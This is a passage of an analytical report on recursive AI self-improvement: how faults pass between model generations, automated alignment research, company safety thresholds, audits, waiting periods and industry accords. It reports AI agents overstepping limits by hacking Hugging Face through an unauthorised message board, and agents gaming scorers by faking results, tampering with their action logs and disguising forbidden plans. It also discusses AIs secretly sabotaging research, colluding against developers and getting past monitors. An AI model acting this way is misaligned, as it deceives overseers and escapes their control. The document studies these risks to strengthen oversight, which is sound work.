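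The episode shows that a company can delay an important training run in a close race without waiting for its rivals to agree. That counts against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, although a six-week delay is a small test of that claim. Anthropic's delay did not quickly stop Google's releases. OpenAI responded to the general mood, though perhaps not to the delay itself, with a statement published on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to make the same commitment, but it set no threshold or timetable.

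A decision by Google or OpenAI to postpone one of its own training runs in the next few months would be better evidence. If neither does, the effect on the frontier depends on how far ahead Anthropic was. If no rival was within six weeks of Anthropic, the delay could hold the frontier back by nearly six weeks, minus any time the smaller experiments recover. If Google was already level, the frontier will advance without delay and Anthropic will have fallen behind.

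## Whether developers could keep self-improving systems under control

Extra time is worth having only if developers can use it to keep control of what they build. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), that means catching each model's faults before they spread to its successors.

### How a fault could pass from one generation to the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a common plan for keeping self-improving systems under control. Researchers start with a model, Agent 0, that they have good reason to believe is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the older model should be able to do the extra safety research needed.

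Suppose, though, that Agent 3 has learned to prefer answers that look good to reviewers over answers that are true. It chooses Agent 4's training data and scores its work, so Agent 4 learns the same preference, perhaps more strongly. People might still notice, but Agent 4's design is more complicated, so they understand less of it and rely more on tests. If Agent 3 also wrote the tests, the tests could easily miss a fault that Agent 3 shares.

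A small risk that each generation of a system will lose the intended aims adds up over many generations. If each generation has a 98% chance of keeping those aims, independently of the others, the probability that ten in a row keep them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For twenty generations, it is about 67%.

The risks in each generation probably wouldn't be independent, because the generations would share data, training methods and reviewers. This could raise or lower the overall chance of success. If all the risk came from one assumption that was either right for every generation or wrong from the start, the chance of success would stay at 98%. But the risk could grow as the models became harder to understand. If it began at 2% and rose by one percentage point each generation, the chance that all ten kept the intended aims would be about 51%.

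Correcting faults between generations improves the odds. If reviewers find and repair half of the faults before a faulty model builds anything, the risk per generation falls to 1% and the chance of ten successes rises to about 90%. If they repair nine faults in ten, the chance rises to 98%.

This works only if the checks don't all fail together. Ten tests that each miss a fault half the time would all miss it about one time in a thousand if their errors were unrelated. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot, the fault gets past all of them about 10% of the time, and running more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

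In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small working example of correction between versions of a model. Their automated process attacks a model, trains it on the attacks that succeeded, and accepts the new version only if it is safer and still follows instructions well enough. If no version passes, the process keeps the old model and stops. It compares each version's usefulness with the original model's, not the previous version's, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. Across four models, the success rate of one kind of attack not covered in training fell on average from 86% to 31%.

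That is a large improvement, although resisting hostile users is only one part of alignment. The process was also easier to trust than full RSI would be, because people fixed the test and the search procedure in advance and only the model changed. An AI in charge of its own development might redesign the test and the search procedure too. Developers could keep some tests out of its reach, but they would have to keep updating them as the models gained new abilities.

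### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about supervision

Correction also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models have. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

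People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Much of the information OpenAI needed was already inside the company but hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it.

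OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they might do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour.

During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some received rewards for work they had completed by cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in the cybersecurity test. In recursive self-improvement, cheating learned this way could pass to the next model.

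OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days to understand how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within hours, the agents had found a way to fake their answers. They put most of their effort into fooling the automated scorer, which included trying to tamper with the records of their own actions. Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

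This is a bad sign for plans that rely on AI to supervise AI. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical". But their refusals did not stop the others, and hardly any agent considered telling a person. Another agent was unsure whether it was allowed to continue, then treated a fellow agent's go-ahead as permission.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, after the attack, also found a number of weaknesses. These exercises give the companies a chance to fix the weaknesses, but they also mean that neither company's monitoring was ready for a more capable system trying to evade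 it.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause rule would have helped in June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. But it could slow a developer down in a race, since every false alarm that takes more than half an hour to investigate would interrupt the work.

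People could still understand and stop the attack, because the agents left written reasoning that investigators could read afterwards and OpenAI could shut the agents down. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. A developer can learn from small incidents before a large one happens, but only if it investigates them.

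### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many developers hope that AI will solve the problem it creates, by doing the alignment research that would keep each new generation under control.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. In it, teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong. Each team had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them and build on the results. Another program scored the models and rejected any method that clearly damaged their general abilities.

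The best method reduced the fault in all ten cases, including on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it less likely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

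The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both reduced the fault and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues think people should choose what to measure, let the AI find promising methods, and then refine them, so they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents' great advantage is that they can try many things cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with the researchers' $150.

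A smaller experiment came closer to RSI. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive much more training on other tasks.

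Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

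### Research that nobody can score

All of this work had clear scores, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important alignment research doesn't. For example, someone has to judge whether a model that passes an honesty test would also be honest when it had the power to do serious harm, and nobody can safely give it that power to find out. Someone also has to combine hundreds of results into one estimate of how safe the model is, although many of those results may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

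Bowkis and colleagues think AI could get these judgements badly wrong even if it was trying to help. Developers train it partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. In their example, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for. Because AI produces so much research, reviewers will also be tempted to check it quickly.

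When people can't check an AI's answers to hard questions, developers could train it on similar questions that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break a hard question into smaller parts that people can judge. It is difficult to know whether a skill has carried over when nobody can check the final answer. Small parts are easier to judge, but someone still has to put them back together and allow for errors that the parts share.

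Human researchers make mistakes too, and in other sciences they correct them by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment may not allow this, because one overconfident assessment could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. They seem partly too pessimistic, since the Hugging Face attack exposed serious faults while OpenAI could still correct them. But trial and error mainly reveals the faults of systems too weak or too careless to hide them, so it might stop working once a model became good at concealment.

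The two papers are consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues chose faults with good benchmarks partly because that made the work safer to automate, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also worry that AI could improve capabilities faster than alignment because improvements in capability are easier to verify. If so, a developer that automates both kinds of research equally would fall further behind on safety unless it limited the pace of its capabilities research.

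### The last human decision

Conitzer welcomes AI's help with alignment research but calls full automation of it "a contradiction in terms". If people hand the work to an AI and stop following it, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. If they fail to align it correctly, they can't rely on its later research to correct their mistake, because a misaligned AI would be doing that research. He allows for one possible exception, in which the AI keeps consulting faithful simulations of people, but nobody can build those simulations now.

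A developer could answer that people would stay in control because they would approve each new generation and keep the power to stop. This is a good answer as long as people are really deciding. Conitzer compares these reviewers to a judge who has to decide on bail after a computer has labelled someone "high-risk" without a clear explanation. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends an even more capable one. People could therefore make their last real decision without realising it and keep approving new systems for several generations. A developer would need to test whether its reviewers still understood what they were approving.

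### Preparing for different outcomes

What people need to get right before that decision depends on what RSI would produce. It might simply fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI. If it took off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome:

1. **A supercharged version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connections that already exist.
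2. **AI that acts in the physical world by itself.** It might run robot factories, build new ones or send out space probes, but people can still understand its reasoning.
3. **AI that people can no longer understand.** It thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way, so people see things changing without knowing what is happening.

Better computer security would help a great deal against an AI that was extremely good at hacking, especially if it also protected automated laboratories. It would help less against an AI that had its own factories, because that AI would not need to break into anyone else's. Controlling that AI would require limits on machines, materials and energy as well as software.

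Monitoring an AI's reasoning could help at both of those levels, but it would fail if people couldn't understand the reasoning. Asking the AI to consult people might also fail. Conitzer compares such consultation to a family asking its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it can't give a useful opinion about the move, even if the family sincerely wants one.

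Preparing for one level of RSI is still useful if RSI reaches another. An AI beyond human understanding could still exploit weak computer security, and people might pass through the earlier levels slowly enough to learn from them. But if progress is fast, they could find that the stage they prepared for has already ended. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show that RSI would stop at a particular level. He notes that Anthropic seems to expect a fairly modest outcome, because its essay on RSI stresses that more intelligence can't make elections come sooner or immediately reveal a drug's effects over decades. Good preparations for that outcome could still be unsuited to a different one.

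### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI might avoid improving itself because it would have the same reason to fear its successor as people do. Salib imagines an AI that wants to make paper clips and builds a stronger one to help. The stronger AI could develop different goals and take the first one's resources, or destroy it to prevent interference.

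An AI couldn't ensure that its successor shares its values by giving it the same instructions, because an AI can learn to value something slightly different from what its training rewards. Suppose developers rewarded an AI for making paper clips, but it came to value bending metal. A successor with the same instructions might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting instead. That successor would be misaligned with the original AI.

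Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities. He expects it to first recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, then become able to build a successor, and only later learn to align one. If he is right, AI of roughly human ability would refuse to build a successor until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AI did.

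The order looks about right so far. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not very good at AI research. Models have since become much better at research, while alignment remains unsolved. But progress hasn't levelled off, and METR found that it had roughly doubled in speed at Anthropic. Salib's exceptions help explain why. He allows that people could keep advancing capabilities themselves, and could use AI tools that have no sense of their own goals. Today's models mostly do research because people train them to follow instructions. His argument about a more independent AI could still hold, but developers could get very far into recursive self-improvement before it applied.

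An AI that understood the danger of a misaligned successor might still decide to take the risk. The people who run AI companies understand the danger too, and they are taking the risk, partly because of their rivals. An AI that expected its developer to replace it anyway would have little to gain by refusing to help. It might prefer to take part and try to give the successor its own goals, deliberately passing on any fault in them.

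If an AI openly refused, its developer could also train it to be more obedient or use a different model. Secret resistance would be harder to overcome. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding errors to code, and that they might cooperate more easily than people because they could inspect each other's programs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AIs can cooperate even when their developer meant to keep them apart. But if AIs worked together to stop RSI against their developers' wishes, people would already have lost control of them.

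## Which safety commitments would have to come with it

A developer that can't guarantee control over self-improving systems might still promise to start recursive self-improvement only under certain conditions. Vincent Conitzer took part in an October workshop, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, whose leader wanted a specific and achievable list of these conditions. After two sessions, the participants had many conditions but hadn't agreed on a common set.

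People have had trouble agreeing on what the safety commitments should cover. Some might count AI speeding up research in which humans still do some of the steps as recursive self-improvement, and that already happens. Others might use the term only when humans do nothing but supply chips and approve what the AI proposes. A rule requiring human approval would change little in the first case, but in the second it would be most of the control people had left.

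They also disagreed about what RSI would lead to, so a condition that reassured one member could seem irrelevant to another. Developers can avoid some of this disagreement by committing to a procedure, because people with very different expectations could still agree on what evidence should stop RSI, who should judge that evidence and what should happen next. The leading companies' policies already try to settle some of these questions.

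### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach its capability threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of normal AI progress in one year. For example, if computing and better algorithms together normally improve training ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (nine times nine).

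Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to even greater acceleration.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI's help does not count toward the threshold if overall progress stays level. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that people alone would make half as much progress as before, but AI doubles what they achieve. Progress continues at the old rate, so the company would not say it had crossed the threshold, even though half of its progress now depends on AI. That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect an intelligence explosion, but people could lose track of how their models are built without an explosion, and the rule would not detect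 that.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, more systematic alignment tests and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model and that even a company's own chief executive could not misuse one. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

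OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in the 2025 versions of their policies, though either company may have changed its wording since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its "High" level, which required stronger security, as a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The "Critical" level was a superhuman AI researcher, or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

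Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress and a higher one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. It recommended tighter security at each level and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

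OpenAI's rule had the toughest consequence, a halt, but it would take effect late, at a fivefold speedup. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which is still far below that level. Anthropic's own threshold comes earlier but doesn't require a halt. OpenAI's halt was also conditional, because the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

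### How Anthropic reached its own threshold

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied partly on its own later tests of the model and on the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 was automating a whole field.

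METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A more important criticism was that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to fully automate it. By autumn, that was the possibility Anthropic had to assess.

In its August risk report, Anthropic was less confident. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish them. METR's second review found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

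Anthropic then revised its position in documents for investors:

- **26 October:** The first public prospectus warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** An amended version admitted that this had already happened to Anthropic in the past. It also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document that accompanies the model, said that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
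- **10 November:** A second amendment said that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

The last two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy sensibly lets the company "observe or expect" a doubling. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old, and a company that waited for proof would decide too late.

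But the forecasts are not public. Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and any date. Ajeya Cotra's earlier view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold makes the determination more believable, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

Little changed immediately. Anthropic removed from the prospectus a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and said that it was "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The delay to the next training run can't have been a response, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October. The 14-day waiting period came 20 days after the determination, but the policy doesn't require one. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish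 had promised on 5 November that a fuller report within weeks would cover where the company stood against its policy and what new precautions it was taking.

The policy's wording may also limit what the determination requires. An outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that it met the threshold as a company, but has not said that any particular model did, so it could argue that the review is not yet required. METR's reviews show that Anthropic is willing to allow outside scrutiny voluntarily, but a safeguard should not depend on that willingness.

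### Human approval, and whether the humans understand

The simplest safeguard is to require a person to approve each important research decision, such as starting a training run, choosing the data or giving agents access to new systems. This keeps somebody responsible and gives people a chance to refuse. It fails when people approve work they don't understand, as Conitzer fears they will.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this is already a problem because AI produces so much output. When Claude "leads" a task, a person supervises and approves the result, but that definition doesn't require the person to understand it. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learning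 a new programming library understood it less well when AI helped them, and were not much faster on average.

A developer can test its review process by planting bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve most of the bad ones, requiring more approvals won't help. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related idea from Chan and others, "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems detect it.

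Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain it without help from AI. No one person has to know everything, but between them they need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and a good grasp of the main findings.

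If the team fails, it must stop developing that research, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work. The team can appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release its work, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Knowing that an auditor might question them would give researchers a reason to read their AI's work more carefully.

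Sampling makes such audits practical, but it is much better at catching common problems than rare ones. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its work, 20 randomly chosen audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one example. But if auditors examine a random 5% of all changes, they have only a 5% chance of examining a single sabotaged one. They can improve those odds by choosing the most important work, but an AI could hide sabotage in work that seems unimportant.

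Researchers could also have an AI coach them before the meeting, then recite explanations they barely understand. Good auditors could catch some of this by asking what would happen if part of the method changed.

More fundamentally, the audits don't require people to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can do that reliably. A team could understand every step of its training process and still produce a model with a hidden goal. The audits would keep people informed about how they build AI, which would help them correct it, but they would need other tests to find out whether the AI is safe.

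### Safety cases and the people who read them

A safety case makes the developer show why it thinks a step is acceptably safe, instead of making outsiders prove the step is dangerous. For recursive self-improvement, the best time to demand one is before training, when stopping is easiest and the new model can't yet interfere. The developer would have to explain how it would detect a dangerous goal, who could steal the model, and what training results would make it stop.

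A case made this early has to rely on forecasts and earlier models because the model itself doesn't exist yet. Developers could deal with this by updating the case at fixed points during training and again before they let the model do research. A model that turned out much more capable than forecast would then fail its next check, even if nobody had seen it misbehave.

The greater danger is that AI will write the safety case for its own successor. Anthropic warns in its policy that, past the threshold, AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such cases. Those standards are right, but nobody has shown how to meet them. Bodkin and colleagues say that no developer has yet demonstrated a safety case for deploying powerful AI that might be misaligned.

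Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, and the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve it. This extra check is well aimed, because "others will do it anyway" is the argument that a company in a race is most likely to accept too easily. But the trust has been slow to use its separate power to request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August report.

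METR's first review shows why someone outside the company should read its case. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence Anthropic gave for it was inadequate. If the conclusion had been wrong, the same evidence would have looked just as reassuring to Anthropic's managers.

Evaluators embedded at a developer all year could do more than read a finished report. They might hear about a worrying experiment over lunch, or ask why staff ignored an alert. A team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an embedded evaluator might have passed the warning to someone able to act on it. McCandlish cites METR's 11-week study, a separate project, as a good example of how greater access gives reviewers a clearer picture.

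Evaluators can fail by becoming too friendly with the company or too dependent on it. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a good start, since they bar anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff. Under the rules, a reviewer's income also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. An evaluator may criticise Anthropic in public but can't reveal its secrets, and the most important evidence is often secret. The public then gets a judgement without the facts behind it, as happened with METR's report. A second organisation with the same access could at least check the first one's reasoning. But even two good evaluators can only give warnings unless someone has agreed in advance to stop in response.

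### Keeping the model from being stolen

These measures apply only to the developer that adopts them. If a thief copies a model's weights, whoever ends up with them can start RSI without any approvals, audits or waiting period. The other commitments are therefore worth little without security.

Anthropic's policy recommends protection roughly equal to level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. It also recommends controls on employees with the most access. Developers can keep weights on isolated computers, limit how fast data can leave them and require two people to authorise a transfer. Anthropic's training delay gave it time for some of this work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security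 by January.

Safeguards can also lapse without anybody noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had contained a gap for 11 months, ai.rud.is reports. That filter doesn't protect model weights, but a similar gap in a security system could let someone steal them long before the company found out. A developer should therefore hire people to keep trying to steal its weights.

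Security is the commitment a company is most likely to keep, because it protects the company's lead as well as the public. But it can also make racing more attractive, because a developer that is sure nobody can copy its model will expect to keep more of the benefit from reaching RSI first. Secure weights also do nothing to control an AI that misbehaves on the developer's own computers, where the AI already has access to everything it needs for its research.

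### How much a waiting period slows things down

A waiting period would slow the process directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could train a new generation every 60 days, with each model helping to build the next. With no waiting period, the developer would produce about six generations a year. If work on the next generation stopped completely during the waiting period, Anthropic's 14 days would reduce that to about 4.9 a year, and the 90 days at the top of the range Amodei wants in law would reduce it to about 2.4.

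In practice, research would continue with an older model. The table shows how much difference this makes, depending on how fast the developer can work with the best older model it is allowed to use.

| Waiting period | Work stops | Older model is half as fast | Older model is 80% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 generations a year | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
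| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In the last column, a 90-day wait slows the developer no more than a 14-day halt to all work would, because the older model can finish the next generation in 75 days, before the newest one becomes available. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is also when progress is most dangerous. The wait causes little delay and achieves little if each model is only slightly better.

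According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's version exempts alignment, security and safety work during the 14 days, and the company decides what belongs in those categories. The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to make the model safer, but it creates another weakness. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher, so a team under pressure could classify almost any improvement as alignment work. An evaluator would need to review the experiments run during the 14 days, as well as confirm that the company waited.

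Because the proposed law would cover only models with much greater capabilities, developers could also avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, not just the one immediately before it.

The rules could make the waiting period useful by requiring a comprehension audit of how the developer made the model, or an evaluator's tests of how the model behaves. If the model fails, the waiting period should restart after the developer has fixed the problem.

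### What would make a promise credible

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An Anthropic employee who wrote in defence of the change acknowledged that the old policy could easily seem more binding than it was.

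Dropping the promise did the company no obvious commercial harm. Three months later, investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). So a rival or a citizen deciding whether to trust a developer's promise should ask whether others can see when it applies, whether it specifies exactly what happens then, whether someone outside the company makes the decision, and whether the company would lose more by breaking it than it could gain.

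| Commitment | Observable trigger | Fixed consequence | Outside judge | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old promise to halt | Partly, through the company's own tests | Yes, a halt | No | Criticism |
| Anthropic's present research threshold | Only with internal data | No | METR can comment but not decide | Criticism |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Not from outside the company | Yes, 14 days | An embedded evaluator could be one | Criticism |
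| Comprehension audits, as proposed | Yes, to the auditor | Yes, work stops | Yes | Depends on the agreement |

As the last column shows, the first three commitments all rely on criticism to deter violations. Criticism matters to a company that recruits people who worry about AI, but probably less than losing a close race. Suppose that skipping a 90-day wait would earn a developer an extra $4 billion, and an evaluator would have an even chance of catching it. A penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If the evaluator had an 80% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed only $5 billion. Better inspection reduces the penalty needed, but no realistic fine would deter a developer that expected RSI to give it a permanent lead.

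A stronger promise might read: "If METR finds that our progress has doubled because of AI, we will not use our newest model for capabilities research for 90 days. METR will decide when the 90 days begin and whether we have complied. If we break this promise, we will forfeit $8 billion that we have already placed with a trustee." METR would have to accept the job, and its estimates are not yet precise enough to settle disputes. With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the company and METR could argue for months about whether progress had doubled. A simpler trigger, such as the end of training for any model that scores above a set level, would be cruder but harder to dispute.

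A developer can also make a promise legally risky to break before a law binds every developer. It can write the promise into contracts with its largest customers, or describe it to investors as a firm commitment rather than a plan. Anthropic's clearest admission about its threshold appeared in a share prospectus, possibly because misleading investors carries legal risk, beside a warning that the company might lose the ability to understand parts of its own research.

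## Whether rivals can be held to the same limits

A company's promise binds only that company, even if $8 billion backs it. If one limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) could bind every serious competitor, the argument that "others will do it anyway" would first be a reason to seek that limit, and a reason to race only if the attempt failed. If no such limit is possible, a careful developer does have to choose between taking part and leaving the work to others.

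A limit doesn't have to be perfect if developers are in a stag hunt, where each would rather hold back as long as the others do. Each developer then needs only enough assurance that the others will hold back. Companies can try to provide that assurance themselves, but they can't force a rival to join. A government can compel developers within its borders, but not those abroad unless their own governments cooperate.

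### What companies can promise each other

The leading American companies made their most prominent joint promise on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

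The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, which describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of these layers limits RSI or the pace of development. An outside evaluator might still notice that AI had taken over the research, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the six companies don't have to share an auditor or a testing method, so they could all comply and still produce results that nobody can compare.

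Connor Martin, who helped run the US committee that reviews foreign investments, judges the accord by whether it is effective, verifiable and enforceable, as his committee's agreements had to be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, words that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody can prove them false. The companies use the firmer "will" only in promising to meet regularly about standards.

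The accord may have slightly more force than Martin allows. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its public pledge. The signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise than to a statement of belief. But even if the accord were fully enforced, any company could still start RSI once it had the four layers in place.

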